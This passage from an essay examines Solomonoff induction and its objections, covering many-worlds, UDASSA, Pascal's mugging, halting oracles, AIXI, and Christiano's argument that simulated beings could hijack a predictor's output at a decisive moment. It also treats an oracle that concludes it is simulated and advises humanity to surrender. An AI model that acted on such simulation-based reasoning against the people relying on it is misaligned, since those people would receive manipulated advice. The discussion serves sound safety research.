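If the programs output probabilities instead of definite results, both give the record a probability of 2^(−n), which lowers each program's weight as much as n extra bits of length would.

Suppose the shared laws take 10,000 bits, the collapse rule 50, and the rule for reading a branch 30. After 100 measurements the collapse program is 10,150 bits long and the many-worlds program 10,130, so the odds are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to 1, in favour of many worlds. A million further measurements would add a million bits to each program and leave the odds unchanged. If reading a branch took 70 bits instead of 30, the odds would be about a million to 1 in favour of collapse. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

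The results are often not equally likely. Suppose each measurement gives a 0 with a probability of 90 per cent. A good code uses fewer bits for the common result, so a thousand measurements take about 469 bits to record. A many-worlds program that treated every branch alike would still need a thousand bits. To match the shorter length, it must weight branches by the probabilities that quantum mechanics gives, and a collapse program needs the same weights to choose its results. Yudkowsky acknowledges that many-worlds raises the question of where these probabilities come from.

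In 2012, a LessWrong commenter called private_messaging raised the problem of picking out a branch, and another, TAG, has pressed it since. They complain that people who call many-worlds simpler pick out the right branch by hand and forget to count the code this takes. If that step added nothing to a program's length, a very short program that prints every possible sequence would be preferred to any physical theory, since its output includes the experimenter's record. Someone replied that collapse theories need the same extra code, so it can't favour them, and that supporters of many-worlds weren't relying on it anyway. Those supporters think that a collapse program does all the same calculations and then also has to produce the collapse. But the person who replied granted that keeping track of branches might take just as much code.

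The collapse and many-worlds programs may be almost identical. Each calculates the wavefunction, uses the supplied bits to select a result, and continues from that result. The collapse program may differ only by an instruction to delete the unused branches from memory, which has no effect on the output. Yudkowsky would count that instruction against collapse. One critic instead described the situation as a collapse program that contains the many-worlds code.

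The choice of machine also matters more here than it does for prediction. When two people use different universal machines to predict the weather, new data can gradually bring their predictions closer together. But if two theories give the same probability to every possible observation, no amount of data can change the odds between them, so someone whose machine has a built-in collapse instruction will always favour collapse. A small penalty for memory use could have a similar effect. One reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* suggested that it would hardly affect most judgements but might change whether many worlds or collapse is favoured. Some collapse theories predict slight departures from standard quantum mechanics, and for those an experiment would be far better evidence than program length.

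### Whether a program describes a world

A defender of Yudkowsky's argument can answer that if the shortest program that outputs an astronomer's observations works by simulating planets, the simulation describes what is out there. On this view, someone who accepts the program should also accept the parts of the simulation that never reach the output, including the ship beyond the horizon and the other branches of the wavefunction.

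TAG doubts that a program's inner workings amount to a theory of the world. In physics, F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration, while P = IV relates electrical power, current and voltage. In both equations, one quantity is the product of two others, and people supply the meaning. A programmer may name a variable "mass", but the program would run identically if the name were gibberish. Reading a theory of the world out of a program therefore takes human interpretation, which is not part of the formal rule.

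Blaine's example is Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 from the counts so far. A forecaster can use it to predict an unfamiliar coin. It also gives exactly the right probabilities in a world where one ball stops at a random point on a billiard table and each later ball stops to its left or right. Blaine concludes that there is no sharp border between rules for predicting the world and rules for how the world behaves. Ashley objects that this confuses the map with the territory. Ashley seems right, since the same short program could represent a forecaster's guess or a billiard table.

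TAG also argues that once the programs all predict correctly, favoring simpler ones can't improve the predictions, so the only reason left to favor them is to identify the truth. TAG adds that there are many measures of simplicity but only one truth, so someone has to show that program length is the measure that identifies it.

This goes too far as a criticism of Solomonoff induction in general. Programs that fit the same past data can give different predictions, as the repeating and literal programs in the first section did for the twenty-first bit, and in such cases a preference for short programs affects the prediction. TAG's argument does work for theories that predict all the same observations, past and future. Solomonoff's guarantee limits prediction errors, and choosing the wrong one of two such theories never causes one.

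The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the gap with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The grid can imitate any computer, so a large enough one could eventually simulate our physics. Suppose that on some machine the shortest program for a person's observations runs the Game of Life until it produces that simulation, then reads off what the person sees. The program's predictions would be perfect, but if our physics is not running on anything, someone who took the program as a description of reality would wrongly believe that a grid of cells lies beneath the atoms. Carlsmith thinks that avoiding this mistake requires confidence that the machine's ranking of programs is a good guide to reality, which the theorems don't provide.

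### Minds that are not made of anything

Yudkowsky used a related idea of simplicity to argue against gods and spirits. He followed the writer Richard Carrier in defining a supernatural thing as one that cannot be fully reduced to nonmental things. This definition covers a soul with some irreducibly mental property, but not a mind produced entirely by the chemistry of a brain.

*Excluding the Supernatural* gives the example of a dryad, a tree spirit who speaks English about the need to protect her tree. Yudkowsky thinks people would stop regarding her as supernatural if a microscope showed that she was made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Such beings sound simple because people don't see the work their own brains do, which is the reason he also gave about Thor's anger. For example, someone who says that God made flowers because God likes beautiful things uses their own brain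 to judge which things are beautiful.

The connection to program length is easy to make, though the essay doesn't mention it. One reader asked why a tree spirit couldn't be a new fundamental particle, like a quark. A quark obeys a short rule, but a fundamental spirit who spoke English would need laws of nature that included English, her memories, and her attachment to the tree. A human mind is just as complicated, but its complexity can develop from simple laws over a long history, so the laws don't have to contain it.

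This is a good reason to doubt that complicated minds are among the basic ingredients of the universe. But Solomonoff induction cannot directly assess whether a mind is irreducible. Every program consists of simple instructions, so the mixture can represent a spirit only through programs that reproduce its behaviour. Two spirits that behaved identically would correspond to the same program, even if one was made of parts and the other was not.

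Yudkowsky reaches much the same conclusion by another route. He advises converting each supernatural hypothesis into a natural one with the same predictions. Whether Jehovah is fundamentally mental or an alien with advanced technology makes little difference to testing the claim that he parted the Red Sea. Either way, archaeologists can look for armour and skeletons at the site, and Yudkowsky says they find none. He therefore opposes excluding intelligent design from science in advance, and thinks the evidence refutes it.

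Here he sets aside a difference that has no effect on observations, but in the quantum case he insists on one. He treats the two cases differently because he thinks an irreducible mind is a confused idea, while a collapsing wavefunction is a clear but unnecessary one. That reason comes from his view of what makes sense and could not come from comparing program lengths.

### Program length as a measure of existence

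UDASSA, a theory about observers, treats observations as basic and so avoids the gap between predicting observations and describing a world. Wei Dai originated the idea on his mailing list in the late 1990s, and the programmer Hal Finney wrote short explanations of it. The letters stand for the universal distribution, another name for the universal prior, and the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under this assumption, people should reason as if their present moment of experience were a random draw from all such moments, weighted by the universal prior.

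For Finney, only information exists, and the universal prior determines how much existence each piece of information has. Supporters usually imagine a program in two parts. One part generates a world, and the other finds an observer in it and outputs what that observer experiences. The shorter the combined program, the more weight the observer has. The bits needed to find one's own branch of the wavefunction are then part of this weight and no longer an awkward addition. After n measurements with two equally likely results each, a branch takes n more bits to find, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^n, which matches the quantum probability.

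The match isn't exact, because some branches are easier to describe. After a thousand measurements, a program can find the branch with only 0s by following a short rule instead of reading a thousand bits. If the rule takes 30 bits, the theory gives that branch a probability of very roughly one in a billion, whereas quantum mechanics gives it 2^(−1000). A critic on LessWrong objected that people don't see simple sequences more often than chance predicts. The reply was that the same objection would apply to Solomonoff induction. An excess of one in a billion is also too small for anyone to have noticed.

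Carlsmith, who has examined UDASSA at length, thinks it has attractions. Suppose a universe contains infinitely many copies of someone in numbered rooms. The person can't assign the same probability to being in each room, because the probabilities would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero, when they need to add up to one. Weighting the rooms by program length gives higher-numbered rooms less weight, so the total can be finite.

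The same feature leads to strange advice in ordinary cases. Carlsmith supposes that the program finds a person by room number, written in binary. He also supposes that each extra symbol divides the program's weight by three, because his machine has a third symbol to mark where the program ends. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, three symbols longer than room 1, so a person should think it 27 times more likely that they are in room 1, even though the people in the rooms differ only in their room numbers.

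He turns this into a bet. Someone will wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Since 2 is 10 in binary, the theory gives room 1 a probability of 75 per cent. Each time, the person can accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5, so under the theory the person should accept. But someone who accepts both times wins $30 and loses $70, a net loss of $40 every time the experiment is repeated.

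Some supporters answer that the weights express how much they care about different observers, not beliefs about which observer they are. This removes the puzzle of why a room number should affect who someone is, but it leaves them caring 27 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the person in room 10. Carlsmith compares this to caring more about people with blond hair.

Room numbers are only an illustration, and the shortest way to find an observer might be something else. Carlsmith thinks this is the more serious problem. Suppose a coin toss leads to ten people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. Two standard ways of reasoning about observers give each person a definite probability of heads, either 1/10 or 1/2. Getting an answer from UDASSA requires knowing the shortest program for finding each person, and nobody does. It isn't even clear that the shortest programs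 divide neatly into a world and a way of finding someone in it.

Carlsmith contrasts this with Bayes' rule, where a quick calculation about a medical test is a small version of the ideal calculation. With UDASSA, he says, he is only guessing what the ideal would recommend. Dai has since rejected UDASSA.

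## Three hard cases for the universal prior

The universal prior does not penalise a universe for its size, so a universe with a billion galaxies can be as probable as a universe with one. This seems reasonable for stars, but it causes trouble when a hypothesis concerns something people value, because a few extra bits of program can make the stakes vastly larger. Pascal's mugging is based on this problem, though the puzzle is mostly about utilities. Dai's story of the halting oracle reveals a real gap in the hypotheses the prior can represent, but the gap barely affects its predictions. The argument that the prior is "malign" depends partly on program lengths that nobody knows, and partly on using the prior to answer the wrong question.

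### Pascal's mugging

In the puzzle by Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
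- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes tall
- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3)

A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits. Yet a short program can compute any of these numbers, and adding an arrow lengthens the program by a few bits.

Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is far more complicated than it sounds, since a program for it has to specify an outer world, its enormous computers and the stranger's link to them. If this takes a million bits, the prior probability is 2^(−1,000,000), or about 10^(−301,030). Multiplying the four-storey tower by that removes only about 300,000 of its 3.6 trillion digits, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger than the tower. An agent that maximises the expected number of lives therefore hands over the money.

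Some readers answered that the stranger might just as well kill the people because he was paid. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a minute difference between the two probabilities is enough to decide the choice, because the stakes multiply it. In Pascal's original wager, one can argue that the infinite rewards promised by rival gods cancel out. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly, and an AI that did the calculation would act on any difference that remained. In *Pascal's mugging*, a later version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote as a dialogue, the mugger stresses that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet.

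Yudkowsky was sure he wouldn't pay, but he could not say what rule he was following. He considered penalising programs for the time and memory they use. That would defeat the mugger's argument, but it might also favour the theory that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because such a universe would take less memory to compute.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, showed that an agent can face it without meeting a mugger. A plan's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If the outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, each outcome adds 1 and the sum is infinite.

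The theorem of de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, makes three assumptions:

1. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and some program can calculate a positive lower limit for that probability from the environment's code. Weighting by program length meets this condition.
2. Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
3. Utility is computable and has no upper limit.

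Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined, so the agent can't use it to compare paying with refusing.

The proof uses a function B that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. B(n) is the largest number printed by any of the first n programs in a list of all programs that might print a number. Each record-setting program can be turned into an environment that runs it, obtains a number N, and shows the agent a series of perceptions with a utility of at least N. The code for this is only slightly longer than the original program. By the first assumption, a computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these environments can shrink. B exceeds that limit infinitely often, and each time it does, probability times utility is at least 1. A sum with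 infinitely many such terms has no finite value.

More evidence doesn't help, because one can write each of these environments so that it first reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, which leaves no observation that counts against it.

### Bounded utility and the leverage penalty

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. An agent could value things other than its own perceptions, in which case the theorem would no longer apply, though the expected utility might still diverge. It could also rule out some computable environments or have an uncomputable utility function. He thinks the simplest way may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees a finite expected utility. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had shown, in a similar setting, that the expected utility of a computable utility function converges only if the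 function is bounded.

Suppose an agent scores the badness of N deaths as N/(N + 10 billion). Ten billion deaths then score 0.5, a trillion score 0.99, and no number can score more than 1. The mugger's threat is worth at most 10^(−301,030), so the agent keeps its five dollars. But preventing 3^^^^3 deaths then counts for only 1 per cent more than preventing a trillion. The limit also has to be low enough, because an agent with a limit of 10^400,000 times the value of five dollars would still pay the mugger.

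A limit doesn't guarantee a best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to other utility functions, also requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Suppose pressing a button at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth nothing. The agent should press it eventually, but it would always do better to wait one more step.

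Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead, in a comment of 21 October 2007 that the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* quotes. His idea became known as the leverage penalty. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, someone who doesn't know which of these people they are should assign a probability of about 1/N to being the one who chooses. The stakes grow in proportion to N and the probability shrinks by the same factor, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

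Program length doesn't supply this penalty automatically. Specifying a typical person among N takes about log₂ N bits, which would produce the penalty, but the person whom a mugger threatens is not typical and may have a short description. Adding the penalty by hand avoids de Blanc's theorem, because no program can calculate a lower limit for 1/N when N may be as large as B. But it also weakens the rule's guarantee by adding log₂ N bits to the possible extra loss against a hypothesis with N lives at stake.

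The result is a kind of dogmatism. Suppose a person's senses deliver ten million bits a second for 80 years, or about 2.5 × 10^16 bits. Programs that store those bits always remain in the mixture, so a lifetime's evidence can raise another hypothesis's probability by a factor of at most about 2^(2.5 × 10^16), which is far smaller than 3^^^3. Even if the mugger demonstrated every power he claimed, the agent would still not believe that so many lives were at stake.

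Bounding the utility function is the better solution. The prior rightly gives the mugger's story a tiny probability, and the problem comes from multiplying that probability by an unbounded utility. Many other priors would have the same problem, because de Blanc's first assumption is mild and is not specifically about simplicity.

### The halting oracle

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, tells a story in which aliens inform humanity that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour, and provide a free sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can and find no mistakes. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud bans the sale. It reasons by the universal prior, which gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, so it attributes the box's record to chance.

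The probability is zero because every hypothesis in the mixture is a program, and no program solves the halting problem. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Dai thinks people would start with a small positive probability and might eventually believe the aliens.

The same problem arises with a more powerful machine. If the hypotheses are programs for a computer with a halting box, the prior assigns zero probability to boxes that solve the halting problem for that kind of computer. Dai had earlier suggested weighting objects by the length of their descriptions in set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. But that prior assigns zero probability to a device that can tell whether any given statement in set theory is true.

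In 2012 Dai collected such worries in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, while granting that the rule seemed to be on the right track. The list includes two arguments that no formal prior can escape the difficulty. One relies on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. Such a language therefore can't describe a device that recognises every true sentence of the language. A prior that gives weight only to things the language can describe gives the device no weight.

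The other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words". That phrase itself seems to define the number in under twenty words. Dai takes any prior P and considers the smallest number x to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than P does.

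One reader objected that Solomonoff induction would not count this as a description, since nobody can compute x from it. Dai agreed, but asked how anyone could be sure that uncomputable physics would never let someone build a device to find x.

The email discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) contains an earlier version, which constructs a rival to P. For each n, the rival assigns a probability of 1/3^n to the first object whose probability under P is less than 1/3^^^n. When n is 2, the rival assigns 1/9 to an object whose probability under P is less than one in 7,625,597,484,987. The ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as n increases, so P can't have the kind of guarantee against this rival that Solomonoff induction has against computable predictors.

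These arguments are good reasons to doubt that any prior deserves to be called universal. Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion by generalising Putnam's diagonal argument. But the arguments are much weaker reasons to replace Solomonoff's prior, because every definable replacement has the same defect.

Dai also asks whether a measure of complexity that depends on the machine is subjective, how the rule applies to experiences that aren't strings of symbols, and what it implies about whether the universe has a creator. The question on Dai's list most relevant to the aliens' box is whether the rule might be good enough in practice even if the beliefs it produces are wrong.

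### Predicting the box without believing in it

Yudkowsky had answered in the 2009 discussion that the rule is only meant to predict as well as any computable reasoner, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. That includes people who believe in uncomputable boxes, assuming a computer could simulate those people.

A reader of Dai's 2012 list described how this would work with the aliens' box. A predictor asks the box whether a program will ever stop, then runs the program. If the answer is no, the predictor predicts at every step that the program will keep running, and if the answer is yes, it gives the program a small chance of stopping at each step. It also mixes in another prediction method in case the box is a fraud. A computer can follow this strategy because the box does the difficult part, determining whether the program stops.

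Suppose that the instructions for trusting the box add 500 bits to a program, and that the aliens' box labels as "never" stopping programs that a forecaster who ignores it would give an even chance of stopping during the test. Each time such a program keeps running, trusting the box gains one bit over ignoring it. After 500 tests the two approaches have equal weight, and after 520 the odds favour trust by about a million to one. An AI that used the universal prior would therefore come to rely on the box, contrary to Dai's story. The prior also gives some weight to near-substitutes, such as a box that checks every proof up to 3^^^3 bits long. No test that anyone could carry out would distinguish that box from the real thing.

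Defenders of the rule on LessWrong later extended this argument to uncomputable universes in general. For example, two orbs might both display the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. No program can compute all of these digits, so Solomonoff induction can't learn to predict the first orb, but it soon learns that the second orb shows the same digits. A person who reasons computably can't do better in the long run.

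Dai accepted in 2009 that an unaided human couldn't beat Solomonoff induction at prediction, but looked for other ways to do better. In one example, an opponent with uncomputable powers builds Putnam's sequence against Solomonoff induction. A forecaster who always says 0 can then make more correct guesses than Solomonoff induction, by a margin that grows without limit.

Yudkowsky replied that the guarantee concerns log loss. The rule can give the correct bit a probability below 50 per cent every time and still lose little more than a predictor that always says 50 per cent, so long as its probabilities approach 50 per cent quickly. For example, a predictor that gives the correct bits probabilities of 40, 45, 47.5 per cent and so on, halving the gap each time, loses only about 0.6 bits more in total.

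Dai's last example is a betting game with no adversary. Let BB(n) be the largest number that an n-bit program can print before it stops. The data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) regardless of the next bit, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. After the first few rounds, someone who knows how the sequence works should always bet on 1, because zeros become so rare that betting on 0 until one appears gives up far more than it wins.

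Dai argues that an agent using the universal prior would keep making mistakes. The agent assigns a probability of more than 2^(−100) to a 0 at any position it can describe in fewer than 100 bits, such as the point where the current run of ones becomes twice as long as the previous one. It bets on 0 there and loses 2^(−100). There are infinitely many runs, so its losses eventually exceed any limit. Neither the agent nor the human can calculate the busy beaver number BB(n), but the human can prove that betting on 1 is better.

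That is a real gap between predicting well and deciding well, though it arises only with an uncomputable sequence and very small stakes. If we read the prior as a statement of what a reasoner ought to believe, the fault in Dai's original story does lie in the prior, because it can't represent the possibility that the aliens are telling the truth. But a reasoner who uses the prior only to make predictions can learn to use the aliens' box about as well as anyone else.

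### Programs with people inside them

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the programs in the mixture might contain intelligent beings who want to manipulate whoever uses it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the case at length. Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and intends to base an important decision on the prediction. The argument runs as follows:

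1. Some short programs simulate entire universes, since the prior has no penalty for running time.
2. Beings with goals evolve in some of these universes and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. They realise that other civilisations may use the universal prior, and that some programs take their output from places these beings control.
4. They write accurate predictions of the camera's data in those places, so that the programs keep their weight.
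5. When the important decision arrives, they write a prediction that will lead the user to do what they want.

To show how a short program can take a dangerous detour, Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacked, this would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest description of our world might work by first describing someone else's world.

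The universes may take very little code to specify. Programmers have written the Game of Life in as few as 6 bytes, in a language suited to it. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads the output, for a total of 16. The 8 bytes are a guess, and Xu's range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, Xu thinks the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, which any program that predicts them must account for.

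An honest program, which simulates our universe and reads the camera, also needs bits to specify where the camera is. The simulated beings can save some of these bits by trying to influence only the cameras that matter. Xu supposes that they care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they might try to influence, because only those use a machine on which their own universe has a short program. If they also care about only one decision in a thousand, they can give each remaining case a billion to a trillion times more weight, an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits.

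Suppose the honest program uses 1,000 bits for physics and 300 for finding the camera. The other program uses 1,000 bits for its universe and reading the output combined, and another 270 for its inhabitants' choice of camera. The second program then starts with 2^30, or about a billion, times more weight. Both predict perfectly until the decision, so the data don't change the ratio. If the second program needed 60 more bits to read the output, the honest program would have about a billion times more weight instead. These lengths are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

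The guarantee still limits the total extra loss to 1,300 bits, the length of the honest program, so false predictions can't continue forever. But the beings may need only one false prediction at the right moment.

### Whether the beings could do it

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then gives false predictions need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Nobody has to write the false predictions into the program, because they follow from what the inhabitants want, just as a short program for the Game of Life can produce patterns that aren't written in its code. Other objections are that the work would use too much of the beings' computing power, or that civilisations with opposing goals would cancel one another out. Xu replies that some universes have computing power to spare, and that the simplest universe may outweigh the others. If a hundred universes were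 equally influential, the beings in each could act with a 1 per cent chance and otherwise leave it to the others.

In a more detailed dispute, in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, argues that the beings can't know how their universe produces output. Even if they work out every other rule of the machine that runs it, they might face 80 instructions that could each write a 0, a 1 or nothing. There are 3^80 combinations, so guessing the right one carries a penalty of about 127 bits. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because nothing they observe is evidence of which combination is right.

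Cohen also doubts that sensible beings would act on such a guess. Someone choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 wouldn't toss a coin to guess the outcome and then act as if the guess were correct. Making the beings act unreasonably may take only a few bits at each step of Christiano's story, but those bits add up over the whole story.

Christiano replies that the beings can send the same message through many channels at once, including giant structures and unusually energetic events, rather than settle on one guess. They can ignore output rules they can't influence. Even if they did all this with a probability of 1 per cent, the penalty would be only about 7 bits. He adds that the program that models our physics directly needs an output rule too. If our physics were the Game of Life, a camera's memory would be an obscure arrangement of cells, and a program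 would need many extra instructions to read it. A civilisation trying to be noticed could surely build something easier to read.

This reply answers Cohen's claim that ignorance alone would stop the beings, because ignorance of the output rule makes both programs longer. But it doesn't show which program is shorter. Cohen's doubt about motivation also remains, since the beings would have to use resources to influence a world they may never hear from.

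*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that beings inside a computable universe can't compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate someone who uses it. They might still reason about it roughly, as people do, but an attack meant to influence one particular decision needs more precision than a philosophical argument does. A real user would also have to rely on an approximation of the prior, and the argument that the prior is malign might not apply to the approximation.

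*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* makes the comparison between the two programs more concrete. It describes a universe, Predictoria, whose inhabitants use the prior, and another, Adversaria, that runs simulations of Predictoria. It quotes a calculation by Dai in which both universes have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions. If pointing to a simulation in Adversaria takes about as many bits as pointing to the real Predictoria, each simulation has about the same weight as the original, so a trillion simulations would outweigh it by a trillion to one.

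According to the post, Adversaria has to be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a late moment may take too many bits. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Predictoria also has to be computable, and its inhabitants have to be able to reason about Adversaria. These requirements make it much less likely that the prior is malign in practice, which is also the post's guess, though they don't refute the argument.

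### Asking for probabilities

The argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign may not need the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks it whether, in ten years, the president will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having accepted their demands. By ordinary reasoning, war would go well.

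But the oracle knows that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers want to influence real oracles, and that the makers' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. If so, the makers will arrange for the president to approve of surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender will please the president.

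Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much. The real case then deserves a thousand times the weight of all the simulations together, even though the oracle is almost certainly in a simulation. Matolcsi argues similarly that someone might see a decent chance of a message from the simulators appearing in the sky within the hour and still refuse to bet $100 on it, because money is worth little in a simulation that is about to end. In this account, the universal prior only assigns weights to cases when there are infinitely many of them.

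This is a good diagnosis of the oracle's advice, and it attributes much of the problem to how people use the predictions. But weighting possibilities by their importance also leaves an agent open to Pascal's mugging. The remedy needs a limit on how important a possibility can be, or a story about 3^^^^3 lives will outweigh both the real war and the simulated ones.

It also doesn't explain why the oracle and the people who built it should disagree about whether they are in a simulation. A farmer who loses his home to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that the farmer probably exists only as the one sentence it has heard from him. Its hypotheses only have to explain the data it receives, so they need not include the rest of the farmer's life.

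A review published with Xu's essay argues that this is the real weakness, and that any powerful reasoner would share it if it favoured simple explanations and treated its own observations as the only thing to explain. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reaches a similar view. Its author had thought that if the universal prior gave simulators serious weight, people should too, but changed position because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, its data could equally well come from the inside of a star, so the fact that the data comes from a robot's camera is surprising and needs an explanation, which the existence of beings interested in robots can provide.

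## The objection that the reasoner stands outside its world

None of the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction describes the reasoner as a physical thing, such as a program running on a computer. Yudkowsky objected to this in 2003. In 2014 Bensinger and Soares argued that it makes Solomonoff induction the wrong ideal for any reasoner that is part of the world, however much computing power it has. They were right that the formula for AIXI, an agent that uses Solomonoff induction to seek rewards, leaves something out. It is less clear how badly an agent would behave as a result, because AIXI can learn a good deal about its own body by observing it from the outside, and some of the behaviour they criticised comes from seeking rewards rather than from Solomonoff induction.

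### Where the boundary sits

In Solomonoff induction, the link between a program and the reasoner's experience never changes. Each program predicts that the next observation will be the next symbol it prints, even if it simulates galaxies, brains and cameras.

AIXI also acts. Hutter's formula for its action in cycle k has this form:

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−length(q)).

Each "max" picks an action, from a_k to a_m, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that might follow. The r's are rewards, and m is the last cycle the agent plans for. The final sum covers every program q that outputs the corresponding observations and rewards when given the actions a_1 to a_m.

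The programs take the agent's actions as input but do not produce them. To fill in its own later actions, the agent takes a maximum at each step, which amounts to assuming that it will keep choosing the best action whatever happens to it. Alex Mennen, a LessWrong contributor, pointed out that the formula sums over possible observations and rewards but not over the ways the world might change how the agent chooses. In this model, actions go out and observations and rewards come in, but nothing in the world can change the process that picks the actions. This separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body.

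No program in the mixture can be a full copy of AIXI, since AIXI is uncomputable. AIXItl also cannot consider a full copy of itself, because it needs about t·2^l steps per cycle and considers only programs that need at most t steps. Even if a program contained a close approximation of the agent, running on a chip in a robot, the formula would still treat the agent's actions as free choices that the chip does not affect.

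Suppose a robot running AIXI can press a button that gives a reward of 2 but ruins its chip, so that afterwards it picks between two movements at random. In each of the next ten cycles, the right movement gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives nothing. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can earn 10. An agent that assumes it will keep choosing well expects 12 from pressing the button, but would get about 7 on average. AIXI could still value the button correctly if most of the weight belonged to programs that ignore its actions after the press and substitute random ones. Much of the dispute is about whether such programs would have enough weight before the robot has ever pressed the button.

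### A game against a copy

In a technical report dated January 2003, Hutter claimed that AIXItl is superior to any other agent limited to length l and time t. That year Yudkowsky told the AGI mailing list that he had an "intuitively fair, physically realizable challenge" that people could pass by reasoning but AIXItl could not. Only reward would count toward the score, so nobody could object that AIXItl failed just because it had a different goal.

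Legg guessed that the challenge involved Gödel's theorem. An examiner might show AIXI a series of mathematical statements, some true but unprovable in a standard system, and reward it for correctly saying which were true. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would do far better than people at this. If the examiner punished it for wrong answers, it would learn whatever procedure the examiner used to mark its answers.

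His challenge was the Prisoner's Dilemma, played against an exact copy of oneself. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2p, so defecting is always better by 1. But two exact copies in the same situation make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and a person who knows this can cooperate. AIXItl can't represent the other player as a copy of itself, so it can't follow this reasoning.

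Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, wrote that he didn't see or believe that people could easily solve problems that AIXI couldn't solve even in principle. He said he had not thought very hard about AIXI, and whatever he noticed about it in a few spare moments had little bearing on Novamente, which his team understood much better. Yudkowsky thought AIXI was a good test of people's intuitions because it is completely defined, so nobody can answer a criticism of it by promising a future feature, as they could with an unfinished design.

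The example shows that a claim of superiority over all other bounded agents can't cover worlds that contain copies of the agent. It is weaker evidence about how AIXI would play a repeated version of the game. Each program in AIXI's mixture receives the agent's action before it prints the result, so a very short program can predict that the other player's move will always match the agent's. If such programs have more than half of the weight, cooperating has the higher expected reward in the current round. The prediction would be correct even though the program models the wrong cause for the match. But if both copies defect from the start, their record fits "the other player always defects" equally well, and they may never discover that cooperation would have worked.

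A LessWrong reader later complained that Yudkowsky judged agents by cherry-picked games, since a feature that helps in one game can hurt in another. Another reader found it absurd to call the Prisoner's Dilemma cherry-picked when it is the usual introduction to problems of cooperation. The second reader has the better case, because recognising a copy of oneself means getting a fact right, and it's hard to see why an ideal reasoner should be unable to do that.

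### The anvil

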